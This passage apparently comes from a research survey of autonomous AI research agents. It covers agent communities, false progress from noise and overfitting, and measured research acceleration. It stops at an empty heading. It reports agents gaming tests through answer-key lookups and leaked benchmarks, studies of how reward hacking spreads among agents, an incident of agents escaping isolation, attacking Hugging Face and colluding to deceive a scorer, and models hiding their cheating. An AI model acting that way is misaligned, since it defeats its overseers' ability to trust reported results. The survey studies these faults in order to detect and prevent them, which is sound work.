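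The agent working on Doc-to-LoRA diagnosed a problem and invented a solution, which is much more than tuning settings. But people had chosen the method to improve and supplied an automatic score, and the test involved finding numbers in artificial documents. Epoch's agents also had a score and did much worse. They may have had a harder job, because they had to improve on a strong method, whereas Doc-to-LoRA had a weakness that an agent could find and fix.

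### Missing taste or missing practice

A lack of research taste would explain why the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned ambitious ideas after weak tests. Lange and colleagues say that autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and are too quick to pursue small gains. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026) compared agents with human researchers using 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Agents with comparable background information often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. The agents' different decisions weren't necessarily worse, so this is only indirect evidence about taste.

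The agents may instead lack practice with slow feedback. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check many attempts quickly. A research project can take months, and its reward may be a reviewer's unreliable opinion, so a model gets few chances to learn when to persist and when to start again. Training on shorter projects seems to help. MLExpert, the small model that practised on Kaggle contests, learned to make better use of its experiments when it got a reward after each result.

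An experiment with the same model that Kirgis and colleagues used suggests that poor taste can't be the whole explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour, and public benchmarks provided the scores. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, as it should have if bad ideas had been holding them back.

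Taste probably matters more when each test takes a week than when tests are quick and an agent can try a bad idea, see it fail, and move on. People may also learn taste from slow feedback. The guidelines that Zhang and colleagues gave their agents include advice from the machine-learning researcher John Schulman, who recommends developing taste by watching which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. If people do acquire taste this way, the two explanations are largely the same.

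Newer models may already be better at learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which older models didn't improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially, which they did over ten games. Feedback is much less clear in research than in a board game, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. But this weakness has started to shrink within months, so it is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

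### What mathematics has that machine learning lacks

Both explanations have to account for the fact that AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm, for example, found an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. A general inability to invent things is therefore not what holds agents back in open-ended machine-learning research.

Mathematicians had already chosen the question, stated it exactly, and agreed that the answer would be important, which is the part of the work that requires the most taste. A proof also settles the question, while a machine-learning researcher with a good result still has to work out whether it came from the new method, a lucky run or an unusual dataset.

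Checking is also much easier in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Machine-learning research covers much of the range between them. A five-minute run on a small model is close to program search, but testing whether a method helps a frontier model can take weeks.

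The proof checker Lean would have rejected the detector agent's conclusion, after six failed approaches, that no approach could work. No program can check the conclusions of a machine-learning paper in this way. Lean also lets agents build safely on each other's work, because a lemma (an intermediate result) that passes the check will not later turn out to be false. But in machine learning, an improvement to a small model may disappear when someone repeats the run or trains a larger model.

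The mathematical projects also had far more resources. At public prices, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost roughly 2,000 times what each agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could spend on its model, and OpenAI used a stronger model. A swarm of that size might do better on open-ended questions too. But it would produce thousands of experimental results, and without an automatic checker like Lean, the agents would have to judge which ones to build on.

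## Communities of research agents

A team of research agents has one owner, who chooses the problem and pays for the GPUs and tokens, while a community has many owners and no common plan. Nobody can order another owner's agent to drop a bad idea or try a different one, so the agents coordinate roughly as scientists do, by reading shared records, chatting, and reviewing each other's work. They also have to rely on results from strangers, so checking is more important than it is in a team.

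The idea of a community of research agents is older than language models. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) traces it to Kornfeld and Hewitt, who proposed more than four decades ago that AI systems could solve problems the way a scientific community does. The paper defines a society of agents by its institutions, meaning its rules for roles, resources, review, reputation and shared memory. The human in charge publishes calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks. An early version with language models was Schmidgall and Moor's *AgentRxiv* (2025), a server where separate groups of agents could post reports and read each other's.

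### A volunteer network for autoresearch

A few days after releasing autoresearch, Karpathy called for a "massively collaborative" version in the style of SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. As adlrocha reports in *Auto-research*, Karpathy wanted it to imitate a research community instead of a single PhD student.

Austin Baggio and teammates launched such a network, autoresearch@home, on 11 March 2026. A volunteer with a GPU gives an agent one prompt, and the agent downloads the code and connects to the shared memory. According to the launch post, *Autoresearch_at_home* (austinbaggio, 2026), the agent then runs Karpathy's research loop on the volunteer's GPU, but starts from the network's best result so far. It can read the record of earlier experiments and publishes its own results, including failures. A new best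 score becomes the baseline for every other agent.

The agents choose their own experiments, with no planner assigning them. Product Hunt's *Autoresearch@home* lists avoiding duplicate work as one purpose of the shared memory.

Within four days the network grew from 13 agents to more than 80 and completed about 2,300 experiments, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. Two GPUs, each running continuously at Karpathy's rate of 12 experiments an hour, could have completed as many in that time. Most agents must have contributed little, since one made 188 runs in a single day. Another wrote 5,895 hypotheses that no agent tested.

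The network reported these findings about five-minute training runs, among others:

- Halving the batch size improved the score by 0.007 bits per byte.
- Better initial parameter values and a few related changes gained about 0.004 more.
- The best network had 12 layers. A 16-layer network had 84% more parameters but fitted in 23% fewer training steps, and its score was worse.
- Weight tying, which uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, ruined the model, with a score of 3.216.
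- Repeating a run with different random numbers changed the score by about 0.002, so many of the reported improvements may be noise.

The last finding may be the most useful. One agent made 100 runs to measure the noise, which takes more than eight hours of GPU time and can't set a record. An agent working alone toward a better score would have little reason to do that. In the network, some agents became verifiers or statisticians without anyone assigning them those roles.

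The other findings are less impressive as products of a community. Karpathy's own agent had already found that halving the batch size helps, and five of the six isolated agents in the experiment by Gao and colleagues found it too. Baggio's stated aim was to prove that agents work better when they can build on each other's results, but proving this would require a comparison with the same number of runs by agents that share nothing.

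Another network, Hyperspace, ran 35 agents overnight on a similar task. When one agent found that a standard way of setting the initial parameters cut the loss by 21%, 23 others received the finding within hours. adlrocha writes that in 17 hours the agents independently rediscovered techniques that had taken human researchers about eight years to formalise, including weight tying. The language models behind the agents had very probably been trained on text describing these techniques, so "rediscovered" overstates what they did. Weight tying failed badly on autoresearch@home, but Hyperspace started from a tiny two-layer model, and a finding from one setup may not hold in another.

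Volunteers can report wrong scores, by accident or on purpose. Baggio argued on Hacker News that this is easy to handle because anyone can run the published code for five minutes and compare the result. But one user found that the links to the code led to error pages. Scores from five-minute runs also can't be compared across different hardware. One of Baggio's teammates used an old gaming PC, and an agent on that machine could test a better idea than the current leader's and still get a worse score.

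### A Society of AI Scientists

The largest experiment with a community is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing scientific papers. From 19 August to 12 November, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server (a site for papers that haven't yet passed peer review) and a chat service, and produced 936 studies.

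The community described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People provided the hardware, set the budgets and chose the broad topics, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and interpreted the results. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

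The laboratories had very different resources. Jiqizhixin's *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, mentions agents running on laptops without a GPU and others with clusters of Nvidia's B200 chips. Every study had to include code that runs, the raw data, and a record that traces the paper's numbers to the experiments' output. The full record covers 1.92 million numbers.

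Two of the results concern the cache, where a language model stores intermediate calculations as it reads a prompt. One agent gave an ordinary model the cache of a version that had been through reinforcement learning. The ordinary model then achieved 86% of that version's improvement on a mathematics test, although its own parameters hadn't changed. Another agent deleted the part of a cache where a model had first stored a fact, and showed that a small add-on could recover the fact from traces elsewhere in the cache in 83% to 94% of cases on artificial lists.

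Jiqizhixin describes most of the discoveries as incremental, though Ahmad and colleagues think some could become standalone papers. A few agents also reached conclusions that human researchers later published independently, such as how self-distillation (training a model on its own output) can fail. Those agents must have been working on questions that specialists also considered worth answering.

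### What the agents checked well

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Human scientists have stronger reasons to avoid correcting themselves, since a correction can damage their careers.

The community also published its failures, and only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Published failures help later agents only if they are real.

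The agents' numbers were mostly accurate. Auditing agents recalculated the studies' main findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. Ahmad and colleagues matched 23,811 statistics to specific entries in the raw data, and Jiqizhixin reports that 93.8% agreed exactly. Most of the rest differed because of rounding, scaling or a change of sign, and none appeared to be invented. In ResearchArena, by contrast, many papers didn't match their code or results. These measures differ, but requiring agents to trace each number to its source probably helped.

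An accurate number can still come from a bad experiment. In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the reviewers ran out of credit and stopped working, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

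The editor warned the community. Within 100 seconds, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Comparing a paper with its saved output would not have revealed any of the four faults, because the programs did produce the reported numbers.

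### Where review failed

The journal's ordinary reviewers read only the text of a paper. In one test, they reviewed 16 drafts with known flaws and 16 corrected versions that disclosed the limitation. They raised the relevant objection to 11 of the flawed drafts and 10 of the corrected ones. The editor concluded that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

An editor who relied on the reviewers' verdicts would have rejected honest and misleading papers at almost the same rate, which would have given agents little reason to be honest. The reviewers did have some reason to object to the corrected papers, since admitting a weakness doesn't remove it.

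Text reviews were more useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The main conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 criticisms the reviewer had called major, and for 24 of the 120 called minor. The reviewers therefore had some sense of which problems mattered, but about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, and someone had to run the code to find out which ones.

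This kind of checking was practical because the experiments were small and the data was available. Reading code or recalculating a result from saved output requires few resources, even for a large experiment. Repeating a training run to see whether the result was luck costs as much as the original run, and few laboratories could pay to do that for a frontier model.

The agents also often misinterpreted negative results. Of 552 abstracts that reported one, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, and a new training method raises the score to 148 on a different set of 200. The difference is 4 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13. The test was too small to show whether the method is slightly harmful or very helpful.

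In a community this mistake can spread, because agents read the record to decide what not to try. If the 0.002 noise that autoresearch@home measured is the standard deviation of one run, a change that improves the score by 0.001 will look harmful more than a third of the time when an agent compares single runs. The record would then list a good idea as a failure, and other agents would avoid it.

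Agents overstated positive results too. Maier reports that the journal found exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and called the result a "collapse" of self-improvement. Adding reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch such errors, because agents built on the same few models tend to miss the same things. MoltJournal, a separate preprint server that Torres (2026) describes in *No. 036*, draws its review panels from different model families where possible. Agents there also have to write adequate reviews before they can publish. But reviewers from any model family will struggle to find a fault that is visible only in the code.

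### How the studies compare with human research

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about new concepts has better support than the claim about rigor.

The claim about rigour comes from a comparison of 202 agent studies with 202 similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers out of 10 with the authorship hidden. The agent studies averaged 9.02 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00. The agent studies also scored about two points higher for keeping their claims within the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance.

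However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers, so the comparison is stronger evidence for that procedure than for agents in general. The Gemini judges also read only the text, and Ahmad and colleagues found that all 21 of the text-only AI judges they tested failed a basic check with scrambled words. Such judges may reward papers that sound careful.

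The evidence about new ideas comes mainly from continual learning, the community's largest topic. Researchers in this field try to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies of the subject with 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agent had built itself.

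This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences reject most submissions, often for lack of novelty, while Ahmad and colleagues counted every agent study on the topic that they considered central. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a perfect judge kept only the agents' best work, either all 25 studies that introduced something new or all 14 or so that beat the strongest method. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of its submissions in 2025, and some conferences are stricter.

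| | All agent studies | Best 32%, at most | Best 20%, at most | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced something new | 20% | 63% | 100% | 90% |
| Beat the strongest method with a fix | 11% | 35% | 56% | 76% |

Selection by a strict enough conference could account for the whole gap in new ideas. But real reviewers are far from perfect judges, so their selection would probably help the agents much less. Even perfect selection leaves a gap in the share of studies that solved a problem better than existing methods.

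Other differences also favoured the human papers. The agents mostly worked with small models, which rules out ideas that help only at larger scale, and they had at most twelve weeks. The community gave full credit for a negative result, so an agent had less reason to keep working until it found a fix. Human authors have a strong reason to describe a modest variation as a new method, because they know conferences favour novel work. That could inflate the 90% figure, though it is harder to exaggerate a win over the strongest existing method.

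According to Maier, when agents and humans studied the same question, only the humans turned their answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use. This observation doesn't depend on the percentages above, and it fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering well but made no significant new contribution.

### Whether the agents built on each other's work

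A community should achieve more than its members would separately, because each discovery gives the others something to build on. If so, the studies should form long citation chains, in which one study cites a second, which cites a third. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, the chains were no longer than if agents had picked their citations at random. Twelve weeks may be too short for long chains to form, especially as most laboratories joined late. The agents also exchanged few messages, about 9,500 in total or ten per agent over the twelve weeks, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm averaged 270 per agent in under four days.

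Agents can also follow each other too closely. In controlled trials, Ahmad and colleagues found that agents who could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is sensible for any one agent, because the best known result is usually the safest place to start. Without a planner to send some of them elsewhere, the agents' choices depend heavily on what they see first in the shared record.

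On autoresearch@home, every new best score becomes the baseline for all the agents, which encourages this kind of crowding. Crowding may do little harm in five-minute training runs, where many small improvements add up, but it is riskier when the best answer requires a different approach from the start.

Two smaller systems try to keep agents apart without giving them orders. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes one of them, Station, which has six agents at a time and isolates each newcomer for its first 20 turns. During that time, the newcomer can read notes left by its own predecessors but can't see the community's shared knowledge or talk to the other agents.

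*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents see everything but recommends experiments away from the current leaders. Its 13 agents worked for almost 12 days with no planner or assigned tasks, though they all had the same owner and the same problem. They had to build a small language model out of 141 existing ones without any training. They reduced the error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte, which closed 62% of the gap to a trained model of similar size. Agents can evidently make a lot of progress on a shared problem without a planner. Measuring how much the recommendations contributed would require a second run without them.

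## False progress from noise, leaks and cheating

An agent that tries hundreds of changes can end up with a better score without having made a better program. There are four ways this can happen:

- In a lucky run, the random numbers used in training happen to give a good score, and the agent keeps a change that did nothing.
- In overfitting to the selection test, the agent keeps changes that suit the particular questions it uses for choosing, but don't help on other questions.
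- With leaked answers, information about the correct answers reaches the agent or the program, for example through training data.
- In reward hacking, or cheating, the agent raises the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Luck and overfitting require no misconduct. An honest agent that follows the research loop exactly will produce both.

### How much progress luck can produce

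Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the score of the same program varies from run to run with standard deviation σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 changes will look about 2.5σ better than the original program's average score, and the best of 1,000 will look about 3.2σ better. The table converts these differences to bits per byte using σ = 0.0007, which Gao and colleagues estimated for Karpathy's task.

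| Useless changes tried | Apparent gain of the best | In bits per byte | "Improvements" accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0σ | 0.0007 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.8σ | 0.0012 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 0.0018 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 0.0023 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 0.0027 | 8.8 |

The last column is for a loop that saves its best score and accepts any change that beats it. If the scores differ only by noise, the second run has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. That adds up to about four new records in 100 runs, which would look like steady progress in the agent's log.

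Karpathy's first chart had 15 accepted changes in 83 experiments, which is too many for luck alone. But luck could still account for a good share of them, because after a large real improvement the score to beat is an ordinary one for the improved model, and a lucky run can beat it. Three or four real improvements, spread evenly among changes that did nothing, would also produce about 15 acceptances. Many changes do harm, though, so lucky acceptances are rarer than this estimate implies. The gains that carried over from Karpathy's 12-layer model to a 24-layer one are more convincing, because a change accepted by luck wouldn't also improve a different model.

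A lucky score also makes later improvements harder to accept. If the saved score is 2.5σ too good, a change that truly improves the program by 1σ has only about a one-in-15 chance of beating it. Running the current best again for every comparison avoids this, but makes it easy for useless changes to be accepted. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, point out that comparing one run of the new version with one run of the old accepts a useless change half the time, unless the loop requires a minimum margin. In their own training runs, such a check accepted a renamed variable 8 times out of 20.

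Repeating the best runs is the remedy for mistaking noise for progress. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving system that detects faked medical images, reports a best result of 87.0, but two repeats of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three, 79.3, was no better than that of a system that had learned nothing. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), one self-training method raised accuracy by 4 points the first time but lowered it by about 3 points and 1 point in two repeats.

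Repeating runs takes little extra computing if the agent repeats only the promising changes. After 100 useless changes, it could run the top five again, four times each. The best of their new averages would be only about 0.6σ ahead instead of 2.5σ, for 20% more computing. Confirming a small improvement takes more runs. As in the comparison of team designs, reliably detecting a true gain of 1σ takes about 16 runs each of the old and new programs, or two hours and 40 minutes at five minutes per run. A gain of half that size takes four times as long. In a long search, gains get smaller as the easy improvements run out, while σ stays about the same, so the later improvements most need repeating and take the longest to confirm.

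Published error bars often don't help rule out noise, because they usually reflect the limited number of test questions and leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts this variation at about twice the size of the usual error bar. Readers also need to know how many attempts a result was chosen from. Ding and colleagues found that for a third of the 24 research systems they examined, neither the number of attempts nor the method of choosing among them was disclosed.

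### When the test misleads

Retraining a program can expose a lucky run, but it can't show whether the test questions happened to suit the program. A program that can answer half of all possible questions will typically score about 12 points above or below 50% on a random set of 16, and about 3 points above or below on a set of 256. If a loop uses the same 16 questions for every decision, it gradually accumulates changes that suit those questions.

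Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it did better on a selection test, and Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on those 600 questions when the selection test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

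False progress is more obvious when the starting instructions are already good, because there is less real progress to make. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, starting from the best instructions it had previously produced. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

A small fresh test corrects much of this error. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the loop had not used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. The test also has to stay out of the loop, because it becomes another selection test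 once an agent sees the result and acts on it.

Better measurement doesn't necessarily lead to better research. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting changes did no better than the simple rule, because they also rejected real improvements. A larger selection test raised the true gains on one task but not on another. So the strongest reason to use a fresh test is to measure how much progress the loop has made.

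Repeat runs and a fresh test can both fail to detect leaked answers. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in the realistic version of the task. The agent may have found the answers by accident, or its model may have learned them in training. A program with leaked answers scores well on every run, and also on new questions if they come from the same leaked source. The fresh test therefore has to contain material that neither the agent nor its model could have seen.

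### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The study consists of 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, predictions and analysis before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. They had instructions to report faulty tests and not to get around them. This made cheating fairly easy to recognise. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

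These percentages don't prove that the agents influenced each other. Some problems may be more tempting to cheat on than others, and cheats would then cluster in certain teams even if no agent read the record. In other experiments, Vaid therefore wrote the record in advance. The groups of agents being compared used the same model on the same problems, and their records differed in only one respect, so a difference in cheating beyond chance must have come from the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

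Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. Adding to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that cheated from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a reviewed cheat went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. An "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed, which is why removing the label has some effect. But a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, though Vaid didn't test this. Research teams use shared records of failure to avoid repeating experiments, so they would need to delete the code but keep a note of what failed.

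Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which is a reason to restart agents between tasks.

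Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was at 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

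These rates don't apply directly to research, where there is usually an honest way to improve the score. In addition, about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Agents have also cooperated in cheating outside Vaid's experiments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

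### Cheating rates by model

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
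| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but neighbouring models are hard to rank. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with research scores, such as deleting another team's file to free up space. It sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

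Which models cheat least can depend on the task and the generation of models. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Anthropic's two models had the lowest rates in those tests, whereas OpenAI's newer models have the lowest in Gray Swan's table. A laboratory choosing a model for its research agents would benefit from testing candidates on its own tasks.

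A model that rarely cheats needs less checking, but it still needs some. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a swarm that makes 1,000 runs will cheat in about eight of them. If cheating produces very high scores, a loop that keeps the best result will probably pick one of those eight. At 62.8%, the swarm would cheat in more than 600 runs, and most of its output would be worthless. Open-weight models may be cheaper to run, but with cheating rates of 16.6% or more, some of the money saved would go on checking.

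### Why copies of a model miss the same faults

Agents built on the same model have the same parameters and learned from the same text. If the model never learned that a certain statistical test is invalid for small samples, every copy will tend to approve its use on them. Suppose a model always misses 15 of every 100 faults and misses 6% of the others by chance. One reviewer running this model will miss about 20 faults, and three will together still miss about 15. If three reviewers each missed 20 faults independently, they would together miss fewer than one on average.

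The same problem affects ideas. Ding and colleagues note that systems usually check whether an idea is new by comparing it with published work, not with what other copies of the agent are proposing. A thousand ideas could each pass this check and still be variations on a few themes.

A reviewer can catch cheating by workers that run on the same model. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer and the workers all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats. Shared blind spots are more worrying for honest mistakes, where neither the agent nor the reviewer recognises that anything is wrong.

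### What each check can catch

| Check | Lucky run | Overfitting | Leaked answers | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new random numbers | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| A fresh, hidden test | No | Yes | If the test hasn't leaked too | Often |
| Reading the code and logs | No | No | Often | Often |

Rerunning code is the easiest check to automate, but the rerun has to use new random seeds. An exact repeat only confirms that the program produces the reported score, and a program with leaked answers would pass that check too. Testing on hidden data doesn't reveal a lucky run, because the trained model may be slightly better even though the method that produced it isn't.

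Reviewers from other model families, as in ARIS, may catch some shared mistakes, but they too need access to the code. Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute. In the UK institute's tests, models didn't always admit to cheating, and reading their written reasoning missed some cases.

Hidden tests can also limit the spread of cheating. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. This matters most in a swarm, where one wrongly accepted result can influence hundreds of agents before anyone notices.

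Human audits are slow, and people can miss things too. NIST had people confirm every case of cheating its AI tool found, but warns that the tool may have overlooked others. Nobody can read the logs of 10,000 runs, but a person can examine the few changes a loop keeps. Karpathy's agent, for example, kept 20 of about 700. Where a gain looks doubtful, the reviewer can ask for repeat runs and a new test.

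Few systems have had any check from outside the loop. Ding and colleagues found nine systems in which the results of one experiment determine the next. Seven relied on their own scores, and one came with no evidence of how its loop worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020, was guided by an outside check. It chose its next experiment using physical measurements and had no language model. Machine learning has no equally independent instrument, but a laboratory can try a change in a larger model, or in a training program that the agent has never worked on, and see whether the gain remains.

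## Measured acceleration of research inside AI companies

Checks like these can show whether an agent's result is real, but they don't measure whether AI agents speed up research. To measure that, a laboratory would have to compare its progress with what it would have achieved without agents, which nobody can observe. OpenAI and Anthropic have still published figures on the question, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to answer it.

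### Why large inputs can produce small gains

A company's research inputs include tokens and hours of agent time. Researchers and agents use these for activity such as writing code and running experiments, and some of that activity leads to better models, the outcome the company wants. A large increase in an input can lead to a smaller increase in activity and an even smaller improvement in models, because agents speed up only some parts of the work.

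Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a project writing code, 40% waiting for training runs and 20% deciding what to do. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 40 + 20 = 64% as long as before, so the researcher completes about 1.6 times as many projects, though spending on tokens might have risen a hundredfold. Even instant coding would let the researcher complete only about 1.7 times as many projects.

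People adapt, though. When code becomes cheap, researchers write more of it and try things that used to be too much trouble. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa models this, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g the number of times faster that AI makes an hour of coding, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Researchers who divide their time as well as possible then get U times as much done, where

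U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody observes g directly. But in the same model, code output rises by a factor of g^σ / [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)], and setting this equal to 8 gives g. If σ is 1, the result simplifies to U = 8^β. These are the values of U for a few plausible settings:

| Time spent coding before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

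So eight times as much code means researchers get perhaps two or three times as much done, depending mainly on how much of their time coding used to take. The true figure is lower if agents write long programs where short ones would do, or if researchers ask for code they never use. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Tripling each researcher's output wouldn't make models improve three times as fast, because testing new methods takes GPUs and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Measuring the models themselves avoids having to infer their progress from researcher output, but METR points out two drawbacks. The measurement comes late, because the benefits of faster research appear only in a finished model. Working out AI's share also requires estimating what human researchers and computing power contributed.

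### What OpenAI measured

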